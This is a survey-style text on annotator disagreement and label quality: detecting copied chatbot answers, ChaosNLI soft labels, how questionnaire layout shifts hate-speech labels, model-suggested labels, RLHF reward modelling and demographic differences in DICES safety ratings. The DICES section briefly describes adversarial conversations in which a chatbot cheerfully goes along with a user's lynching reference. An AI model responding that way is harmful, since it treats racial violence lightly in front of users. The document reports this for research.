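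Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check for copied chatbot answers that works when annotators only click labels. The researcher has a chatbot label the items, then looks only at those given the same label, such as 100 fragments it called "finding". An annotator gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same fragment, and loses one if the annotator's answer on one fragment matches the colleague's answer on another. Someone who copied the chatbot answered "finding" every time, so the gains and losses cancel. A careful annotator scores above zero by spotting some of the same exceptions as other careful annotators. The check requires human answers to be more closely related to each other than chatbot answers are, after accounting for the researcher's chatbot labels. This condition held in two datasets of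 subjective judgements when the annotators used the same chatbot model as the researcher. The cheating in these tests was simulated, and the method gives no guarantee against people who look at each item before deciding whether to copy.

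## Sentence pairs read by a hundred annotators

Three to five votes per item, as in the Reddit emotion data, are too few to show how people split on any one item. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100, and researchers have used it to study whether label smoothing can replace annotators, how many annotators a soft label needs, and how much disagreement is error. It dates from 2020, before annotators could copy answers from ChatGPT.

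### True, false or neither

The task is natural language inference. An annotator reads two sentences, assumes the first is true, and decides whether the second is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, "A guitarist is playing in a band" entails "Some people are performing".

The pairs come from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes how, for each photo caption in SNLI, a writer made up one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MNLI used the same approach with a wider range of speech and writing. Each pair therefore has an answer that its writer intended, but readers may not recognize it. Both collections used the majority of five labels as the official answer.

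Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 pairs whose official label had won by three votes to two. In one pair, the first sentence describes a person at sunrise "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty annotators chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Parachutes usually bring people down safely, but the first sentence mentions no danger, and the person may be gliding for fun.

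On other pairs, the extra votes produced a clear majority. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the new 100 chose neutral. The new majority differed from the official label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These rates are high because the researchers picked pairs with narrow original majorities. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI set and 5% of the full MNLI set from which the pairs came.

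Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use it to detect careless annotators. Instead, they tested annotators on clear pairs, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. Newcomers had to get five of these right and then complete a short training round. About one in ten of the pairs they saw after that was a clear pair. About 40% failed the first test, and the researchers later blocked another 14% for low accuracy. Those who remained gave the expected answer on about 92% of clear pairs. Careless mistakes alone could therefore explain a 93 to 7 split between answers, but not a 50 to 50 split.

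### Disagreement that more votes do not remove

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether disagreement is only noise around a single answer by replacing the three options with a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If it is only noise, a second large group could still split evenly on the parachute pair when given three options, but its ratings should cluster around one point on the slider. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk rated each pair. Removing unreliable annotators left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

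For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which represents one shared answer plus noise, and the second could use several bell curves. Under the second model, 20% of the pairs had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-out ratings. On one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs showed a single consensus, so the results are evidence of lasting disagreement on a substantial minority of items.

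Annotators did not agree more when they had more context, even though missing context may lead people to imagine different situations. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared single words, sentences and whole paragraphs, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the rise. The evidence for separate clusters of ratings also grew between words and sentences, but not between sentences and paragraphs.

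Nie and colleagues had 100 other people judge a sample of the ChaosNLI pairs, and the KL divergence between the two groups' votes was only 0.04. The lowest divergence from the human votes that any of nine language models achieved was 0.47 on the SNLI pairs and 0.67 on the MNLI pairs. A split that a new group reproduces is not random, but it could still come from two readings of the instructions, since some people may judge what strictly follows and others what is probably true.

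The models' accuracy dropped from about 90% on the pairs where annotators agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, found a similar pattern in a classifier for toxic comments. Its error rate fell from 5.3% to 1.8% when they weighted each comment by how strongly the annotators' votes leaned one way.

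### Soft labels against five strengths of smoothing

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran a control missing from much of the earlier work on soft labels. He took DeBERTa, a small language model already trained on the task with hard labels, trained it further on 2,179 ChaosNLI pairs, and tested it on 467 others. The labels for this further training were majority labels, majority labels smoothed by one of five amounts, or the full distribution of 100 votes.

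The last column of the table gives the correlation, across test pairs, between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the human vote. It measures whether the model's predictions are more uncertain on the pairs that people disagree about more. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence from votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
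| Majority | 76.9% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed by 5% | 76.5% | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothed by 10% | 76.2% | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed by 20% | 76.4% | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed by 30% | 77.4% | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed by 50% | 77.5% | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| 100 votes | 77.8% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy. Smoothing the majority labels by 20% improved KL divergence by more than half as much as soft labels did, without any extra annotation. Soft labels also raised the entropy correlation from 0.487 with majority labels to 0.643, but no amount of smoothing raised it noticeably.

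With three classes and 30% smoothing, every pair's target gives the majority class 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The parachute pair and the headphones pair therefore both get a target with an entropy of 0.639, although the entropies of the human votes are 0.693 and 0.254. A model can't learn from these targets that people dispute the first pair much more than the second. The targets also give contradiction a probability of 0.1 on the parachute pair, though nobody chose it. The correlation of nearly 0.5 must come from what the model learns from the text and the majority labels.

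More smoothing reduces the error on some pairs but increases it on others. On the third of test pairs that people disagreed about most, smoothing by 50% gave a slightly lower KL divergence than soft labels (0.143 against 0.167). On the third they agreed about most, it gave more than twice the divergence of soft labels (0.265 against 0.121).

The advantage of soft labels over smoothing held up in several checks. When Kohli built the training labels from 80 annotators and tested against the other 20, the correlation was 0.577 with soft labels and at most 0.417 with smoothing. A larger model, RoBERTa, reached 0.615 with soft labels and at most 0.366 with smoothing. Rescaling the smoothed model's confidence after training did not close the gap.

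Kohli did not test giving every pair in a class the same soft label. With small photographs, using one soft label per class gave most of the gain on new pictures. In this task it could give only three different entropies, one for each majority class, so it would probably not help much in ranking individual pairs. The choice of data also favours soft labels, because ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which five annotators had already disagreed.

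### How many annotators are enough

Few projects can afford 100 votes per item. Nie and colleagues paid roughly five cents per judgement. At that rate, 100 votes cost $5 per pair and ten cost 50 cents. Kohli therefore drew smaller random crowds from the 100 votes and repeated the training 25 times for each size. The next table shows how much of the improvement gained by replacing majority labels with 100-vote labels each crowd size achieved, and the standard error of a 62% vote share at that size.

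| Annotators per pair | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation | Standard error of a 62% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |

About ten annotators are enough to match the overall distribution of votes, but ranking pairs by how much annotators disagree about them takes 20 to 50. This fits with the clear gains Pavlovic and colleagues got from about six annotators per digit. Matching the distribution also took fewer annotators than ranking in DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings, and with RoBERTa.

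Suppose one sentence pair splits people 62/25/13 across three labels and another splits them 75/15/10. With N annotators, the standard error of the first pair's leading share is √(0.62 × 0.38 / N). The leading shares differ by 0.13, which is less than the standard error with ten annotators, so samples of that size will often put the two pairs in the wrong order. With 50 annotators, the difference is nearly twice the standard error. Small samples can also miss uncommon labels. If 13% of people would choose contradiction, the chance that no annotator does is 50% with five annotators, 25% with ten and 6% with 20.

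Matching the distribution is easier because errors in the votes on different pairs partly cancel out over a large training set. The model can learn roughly how much probability the most common answer should get without an accurate target for any single pair. Kohli adds that KL divergence depends mostly on the largest class, whose share takes fewer votes to estimate than the shares of smaller classes.

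Because of this pooling, a model trained on very few votes per pair can predict the entropy of all 100 votes better than those few votes do. The entropy of three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, while a model trained on three votes per pair reached 0.57 on pairs outside its training data. With ten votes per pair, the votes did better, at 0.74 compared with 0.61 for the model. Someone who only needs to know which items in a fixed collection are contested may do better to ask ten people about each than to train a model.

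It also helps to add a third of a vote to every class, so that a class nobody chose doesn't get a probability of exactly zero. In a test with one starting point for the model, this lowered the KL divergence with ten annotators from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 reached with the full crowd. It did not significantly improve the entropy correlation.

The thresholds varied between runs and may not hold for tasks with more classes or larger training sets. Kohli also used all 100 votes on a separate set of pairs to decide when to stop training, which a project with ten annotators per pair could not do. Because every crowd size used the same pairs, the experiment does not show whether a fixed budget is better spent on more votes or on more pairs.

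### Calibration against a split vote

Suppose a model predicts 62% entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction for each of 100 pairs, and people split in the same proportions on each pair. The majority label is always entailment, so the model's top answer is always right. Its confidence is 62% and its accuracy is 100%, which gives a calibration error of 0.38. To remove the error, the model would have to assign entailment a probability of 100%, although 38% of people chose another label.

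A classifier can match human votes more closely and still have a higher calibration error. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs. A hypothetical classifier that predicted the exact split of human votes had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, trained on ordinary labels and right 74% of the time, had 0.14. In Kohli's experiment, soft labels gave predictions much closer to the votes than majority labels did, but a higher calibration error (0.098 against 0.036).

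Baan and colleagues instead propose comparing the two distributions on each pair by halving the sum of their absolute differences. For a prediction of 90/7/3 and a vote of 62/25/13, this gives (0.28 + 0.18 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.28. The choice of measure affects which fixes seem to work. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one constant, cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average distance from the votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect predictions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) found that temperature scaling moved the two kinds of calibration in opposite directions on the Reddit emotion data.

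*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that the share of people who choose an answer may differ from the probability that it is correct. The Dawid–Skene example of a 60 to 40 split showed that this is true of factual questions. The objection is weaker for the parachute pair, where "correct" has no clear meaning beyond how people read the sentences.

### Mistakes and valid readings

Even 100 votes can't show which minority answers are mistakes, so Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked annotators to explain their labels. They collected labels for 500 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, and Chew and colleagues later used these labels to test their statistical model. The four annotators, who had training in computational linguistics, could give a pair more than one label and wrote a sentence to justify each. In an anonymous review, they then judged whether each reason,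 including their own, made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

In one pair, the first sentence is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, with the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four annotators later rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it. Two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted that. The fourth chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. Two of the others accepted this reason, but the annotator who wrote it no longer did, so it counted as an error.

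| | Labels across the 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own authors | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most colleagues | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators judged 129 of their own 878 labels (14.7%) to be errors. That share understates how much of the disagreement was error, because most pairs keep at least one good label. The average number of labels per pair beyond the first fell from 0.76 to 0.50 after the self-check, so errors accounted for about a third of these extra labels. Using colleagues' judgements instead would remove nearly two thirds of them, but a colleague may reject the reason for a label simply because they read the sentences differently.

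Even the estimate of a third is uncertain. Annotators who saw three colleagues' reasons may have given up a defensible reading, or kept a bad one because they remembered writing it. Four trained people's judgements of contested pairs are also a poor guide to error rates in a large crowd.

Rare labels were more likely to be errors, but most were valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Deleting the least popular labels would therefore have removed more valid labels than errors. GPT-4 was also given the written reasons, and 46 of the 100 labels it ranked as most likely to be wrong were errors, about as many as in a ranking based on peer judgements (47).

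In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four language models write reasons for labels and then check them. The models wrote reasons for nearly every one of the three labels on each pair, whether or not a person would have chosen that label. Under the most lenient check, they rejected an average of 16.8% of their own reasons, while the human annotators had rejected 11.4% of theirs. These figures are not estimates of the same error rate, because the models had written many more implausible reasons.

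The researchers also tested whether removing errors produces better training labels. They trained a small language model, BERT, on the VariErr pairs, giving equal probability to each remaining label, and compared its predictions on other pairs with the ChaosNLI votes. (Their KL figures appear to be averaged over the three classes instead of summed, so they are not comparable with Kohli's.)

| Training labels | KL divergence from votes |
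|---|---|
| Human labels, all | 0.170 |
| Human labels, errors removed | 0.251 |
| Nearly equal probability for all three classes (unchecked model labels) | 0.118 |
| Labels checked by Llama-70B, the best result | 0.072 |

Removing the errors that people had found in their own work made the match worse. The measure strongly rewards soft targets, and removing errors makes targets harder, which may explain this. In the third row, before any checking, Llama-70B gave a reason for all three labels on nearly every pair, so its targets contained almost no information, yet they still scored better than the human labels. A fair test would keep the softness equal while changing which labels remain. The ChaosNLI votes also contain errors, so a model trained on perfectly cleaned labels would score lower for leaving them out. The labels checked by Llama-70B did carry real information, since they did much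 better than equal probabilities, but the experiment does not show that language models are better than people at telling mistakes from valid readings.

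## Hate-speech labels from five versions of one questionnaire

The ChaosNLI annotators all answered the same question with the same three options, so their votes can't show how much the question itself contributed to their disagreement. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) measured that effect by randomly assigning 917 people on Prolific to one of five screen layouts. Each person judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language.

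### Two questions, five layouts

The 3,000 tweets came from an older collection, and the researchers deliberately included many that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Each person judged up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received three judgements per layout. Everyone read the same tutorial. It defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members, and offensive language as language that is highly offensive but is not hate speech.

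One layout put both labels and "neither" on a single screen and let annotators tick both labels. Two layouts used a separate screen for each question and differed only in which question came first. In the other two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then answered the other question for the same tweets.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
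| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest hate-speech rate is a quarter higher than the lowest, although the tweets and definitions were the same. Some of the smaller gaps may be chance, because each layout had only about 180 annotators and some people use a label much more readily than others. If annotators' personal rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two layouts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two-screen layouts could therefore be chance, although Kern and colleagues report it as significant. The gaps of five to seven points are harder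 to explain by chance.

### Majority labels from three people

Kern and colleagues also took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts in pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures are weaker evidence that layout matters than they look, because the majority label from three people is unstable even when the layout stays the same. If 40% of people would call a tweet hateful, two random groups of three reach different majorities 46% of the time.

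A made-up dataset shows how much this lowers alpha. Suppose the share of people who would call a tweet hateful is 5% for each tweet in half of the dataset, 40% for each in the next quarter, and 70% for each in the last. The overall rate is 30%, about the same as in the experiment. Alpha between two groups of three people using the same layout would be 0.50, within the range that Kern and colleagues found between different layouts.

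A second group of three for each layout would have provided the baseline. Without it, the better evidence is the variation in agreement between pairs of layouts. For offensive language, the one-screen layout had alphas of 0.63 to 0.66 with the other four, which had alphas of 0.70 to 0.74 with each other.

### Order, fatigue and stopping early

The two-screen layouts differ only in question order, which had little effect. Offensive labels differed by 0.3 points between the two layouts, and hate-speech labels by 1.4 points.

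Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, used the second label less often. Fatigue could explain this if tired people tend to click "no". Having already read and judged every tweet could also explain it. Someone who had called a tweet hateful might decide that it could not also be "offensive", since the tutorial defined offensive language as falling short of hate speech. The design cannot separate these explanations. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a follow-up that tracked labels over the course of the task. Both labels became slightly less likely as people worked through more tweets. Annotators may have been tiring or getting used to the language.

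The low rates on the single screen have at least two possible causes. Annotators may have stopped at the first acceptable answer, as people often do with tick-all-that-apply lists, and so missed "offensive" below "hate speech". Or they may have treated the two labels as alternatives because they saw them together. Both would reduce offensive labels more than hate-speech labels, which is roughly how the single screen differed from the two-screen layouts. Reversing the list would help to separate the two explanations, because annotators who stop early would then tick "offensive" and skip "hate speech". Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included this sixth layout.

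It is also unclear whether splitting the questions generally raises the number of labels. In a similar 2022 experiment by Beck, Eckman, Chew and Kreuter, annotators called 40.0% of tweets offensive on one screen but only 34% to 35% on two, the opposite of the later result. Hate-speech labels fell from 46.6% to 39.3% when the hate-speech question came second, a much larger order effect than in 2023.

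*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about fatigue over weeks. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets collected for the southern African language Setswana. Their agreement, on a chance-corrected score similar to alpha, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Faster work does not seem to explain the drop, since the students sped up most before agreement fell and worked equally fast on agreed and disputed tweets.

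The researchers suspect that annotators increasingly chose labels without much thought, because the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. This is weak evidence, because randomly ordering labels with the dataset's overall mix would give runs averaging 1.6, and a few batches with a more uneven mix could produce the increase.

Timing was much more strongly associated with agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on the 2,148 that they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that academic deadlines spread the work out and lowered agreement. Alternatively, the students may sometimes have worked side by side and conferred, although the labelling tool did not show them each other's answers. If so, the early agreement was too high, and part of the decline was a return to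 independent judgement.

The order of the items also affects labels. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three datasets that the previous item could pull the next label closer or push it away. Giving each annotator a different random order prevents these effects from all falling on the same items.

### Models trained on each layout

Kern and colleagues tested whether the differences affected models by training BERT separately on each layout's judgements of 2,250 tweets and testing it on the other 750. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases, against the combined judgements from all five layouts. It ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech.

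Unlike the networks trained on ambiguous digits, which did best on labels from their own source, a model trained on one layout predicted that layout's test labels no better than models trained on other layouts did. The likely reason is that a layout mostly changes how readily people use a label and has less effect on which tweets seem worst to them. Random differences between three annotators can easily hide that smaller effect.

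The models' predictions support this explanation. For hate speech, models trained on labels from different layouts agreed with each other much more (alphas of 0.75 to 0.84) than the majority labels had, presumably because training on thousands of judgements averages out much of the noise. For offensive language, the model from the one-screen layout still agreed less with the other models (alphas of 0.68 to 0.75) than they did with each other (0.86 to 0.90). This difference is the best evidence in the experiment that a layout can influence a trained model.

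Scores also depended on the layout used to collect the test labels. With the one-screen layout, models generally did worse at predicting offensive language and better at predicting hate speech. Scores from tests with different layouts are therefore not directly comparable. No layout was clearly best, so Kern and colleagues suggest using several within one dataset. This would prevent any one layout from affecting every label, though it would not show which rate of hate speech is correct.

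### Language models and the same tweets

Synthetic labels also have this problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including GPT-5.4, label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model answered the two questions together and in which order, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

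When the researchers repeated a design with the same model, median agreement was 0.91 on a chance-corrected score. It fell to 0.76 when they changed the design. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

In the designs that did not ask for confidence, the standard deviation of the models' label shares was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 across the five human layouts. This does not prove that models are more sensitive to questionnaire design than people, because the two sets of designs were different. For example, only the models were shown six tweets at once, which lowered the share they labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average.

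People and models also reacted differently to similar changes. Asking both questions together lowered the share of text that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points and raised the models' share by 2.7. A pilot study with human annotators is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a new prompt. Reiter and colleagues trained no classifiers on these labels, so the effect on later models is unknown.

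### Written rules, pictures and difficult cases

Instructions can matter as much as layout. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 156 professional annotators and 708 Mechanical Turk workers mark surgical instruments in 14,040 images. One third of the images came with short written instructions, one third with long ones, and one third with the long ones and example pictures. They counted an annotation as a severe error if it did not overlap the true instrument at all.

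The long text was no better than the short one, with a median increase in severe errors of 0.4% across the five annotation providers. Adding pictures to the long text reduced severe errors at every provider, by a median of 33.9%. The pictures mainly helped people find the right object, since they made no significant difference to how accurately people outlined an object once they had found it.

No group had pictures with the short text, so the long text may have been unnecessary. The pictures may have added information as well as clarity. *Quality Assured* (2024), which reuses the three types of instruction, says that the long text covered some rare cases and that the picture version also illustrated rare cases.

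The choice of annotator had an even larger effect. With the same instructions, a professional's odds of a severe error were about a tenth of a Mechanical Turk worker's.

Instructions can settle only the difficult cases their writer has thought of. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, therefore asked crowd workers to look for such cases before any labelling began. For the question "Is there a dog in this image?", workers searched the web for pictures that the instructions did not settle and gave each one a short name, such as "toy dog". The researchers decided which cases should count and added them to the instructions for new workers. One worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua under the name "toy dog", and the researchers learned from it that the term also means a small breed.

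They tested the method on six versions of the task, each with its own question or rule about what counted. Nine people judged each image.

| Added to the written question | Average accuracy, six tasks | Accuracy when wolves and foxes counted as dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Pictures of ambiguous cases | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Names of ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 91.0% |
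| Pictures and names | 88.6% | 87.0% |

Names worked slightly better than pictures, perhaps because the word "cartoon" describes a whole category, while a picture of one cartoon dog doesn't show which category is meant. In the task with wolves and foxes, workers given random examples labelled only 41.7% of the ambiguous images correctly, and the majority vote of nine was wrong.

These gains are probably larger than a typical project would see, because the researchers chose the clarifying cases, set the correct answers and tested workers on a set that included ambiguous images workers had found. But workers did apply the clarifications to new cases. After learning that robot dogs did not count, they labelled stuffed toys correctly 89% to 100% of the time, compared with 22% after seeing random examples.

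For hate speech, the same method would probably increase agreement by deciding contested cases in advance. Kern and colleagues already did some of this in their tutorial, where they told annotators that a tweet protesting against the team name "Redskins" was offensive but not hateful. Annotators who then agree about similar tweets may only be following the tutorial, so the vote no longer shows what they would have thought without it.

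### Labels suggested by a model

Many projects now show annotators a model's label and ask them to check it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 people who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, such as reasons for getting a COVID vaccine. Five people judged each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

When annotators worked without suggestions from GPT-4, the crowd's labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's choices, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably change how helpful they found the suggestions. Annotators were no faster with suggestions, but they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

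The suggestions made the models look much better. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw Llama's suggestions instead.

GPT-4's suggestions made annotators' choices more alike. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so a soft label built from these votes would understate how much people disagree when they judge independently. Annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 19 of 200 quotations, up from four, which is enough to change a researcher's conclusions about why people got vaccinated. The suggested labels were not necessarily worse, since unassisted annotators had to keep 20 themes in mind and may have missed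 some that GPT-4 found. There was no independent answer key to check either set against.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with known answers. They asked 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures taken from company reports. They presented each figure as an AI's answer, but had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors. Every participant saw these suggestions, so the experiment measures how people review them, but not whether people would have done better without them.

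Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). The extra work seems to have discouraged careless rejections as well as justified ones.

People with more negative attitudes to AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Neither making the first three suggestions all right or all wrong nor offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants clearly affected later answers. Pay may matter in other tasks, since *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that both higher pay and clear rules improved image labelling.

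The type of error affected detection far more than any of these conditions did. Participants caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the written rules to detect.

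## Ratings of chatbot answers by different people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers turn annotators' ratings of chatbot answers into a score, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Anything that influences the ratings, including the annotators' backgrounds and their mood on the day, can therefore affect the answers every user gets.

### From a choice to a score

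Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of answers from many language models. When asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

A reward model learns from such choices. It is usually a language model adapted to output a single number, r, for each answer to a prompt. The standard assumption is that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

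P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximise the average score of its answers minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, τ, times the KL divergence between the chatbot's current answers and those of the model it started from. It discourages the chatbot from drifting towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's score.

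Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B at the start. With τ = 1, it ends up giving A 60% of the time, which matches how often the annotators preferred A. With τ = 0.1, A becomes about 58 times as likely as B, so the chatbot gives A 98% of the time, even though the reward model has learned the 60 to 40 split exactly. A small change in who rates the answers could therefore have a large effect on the chatbot.

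### Safety ratings from India and the United States

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has enough ratings per conversation to compare groups of annotators. In the conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Annotators answered questions about whether the chatbot's last reply involved harm, bias, misinformation, politics or violations of company policy. A "yes" to any question made the overall rating "unsafe".

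| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Annotators | 173 in India and the United States | 123 in the United States |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Recruitment balanced by | Country and gender | Ethnicity, age and gender |

The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 annotators in DICES-350 for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 rated conversations safe just over 60% of the time, unsafe 33% and unsure 6%. Their majority label differed from an in-house safety expert's on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. The researchers counted a single "yes" as unsafe, which should have made the crowd stricter, so that rule cannot explain the gap.

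In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Of the 25 White annotators, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. The share was 55% in the youngest age group and 67% in the oldest, and 61% among women and 55% among men. With groups this small, several of the 350 conversations would show an ethnic gap this wide by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here given the subject, but one striking case does not show how much the groups differ on average.

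To estimate that, Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings of all 1,340 conversations by 252 annotators:

- **Ethnicity** made no clear difference by itself, except for a mixed category of seven people.
- **Gender** probably made some difference (89% probability), but the chance that it was large was only 38%.
- **Ethnicity and gender together** mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to report a problem. The first figure probably rests on about a dozen women.
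- **Age** had a strong effect, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. The results section says that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings, while a figure caption says that "unsafe" ratings fell with age.

The model did not include country as a separate factor. The largest differences were between rounds of data collection. South Asian annotators had an estimated 63% chance of calling a conversation safe in the first round and 11% in the third. The first round included annotators recruited in India and the United States, and the third only those recruited in the United States, but the third also used different and more provocative conversations. The analysis therefore does not isolate the difference between annotators in the two countries.

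*GRASP* (2023) measures agreement within and between groups of annotators. It then uses permutation tests, which shuffle annotators' group membership to see how often chance alone produces an equally strong pattern. It found systematic differences between demographic groups in DICES-350 and in a set of offensiveness ratings from 4,000 people in several cultural regions. The characteristics that mattered depended on the task.

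### How well background predicts a rating

A real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to any one person's rating. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 (asking about the weather) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). A language model had written the prompts at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly from the middle levels, where they expected disagreement. Each person rated every prompt and answered questions about their background, values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

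Prompt features explained 27% of the variance in ratings, while annotator traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity, religion, income and sexual orientation had no significant effect by themselves.

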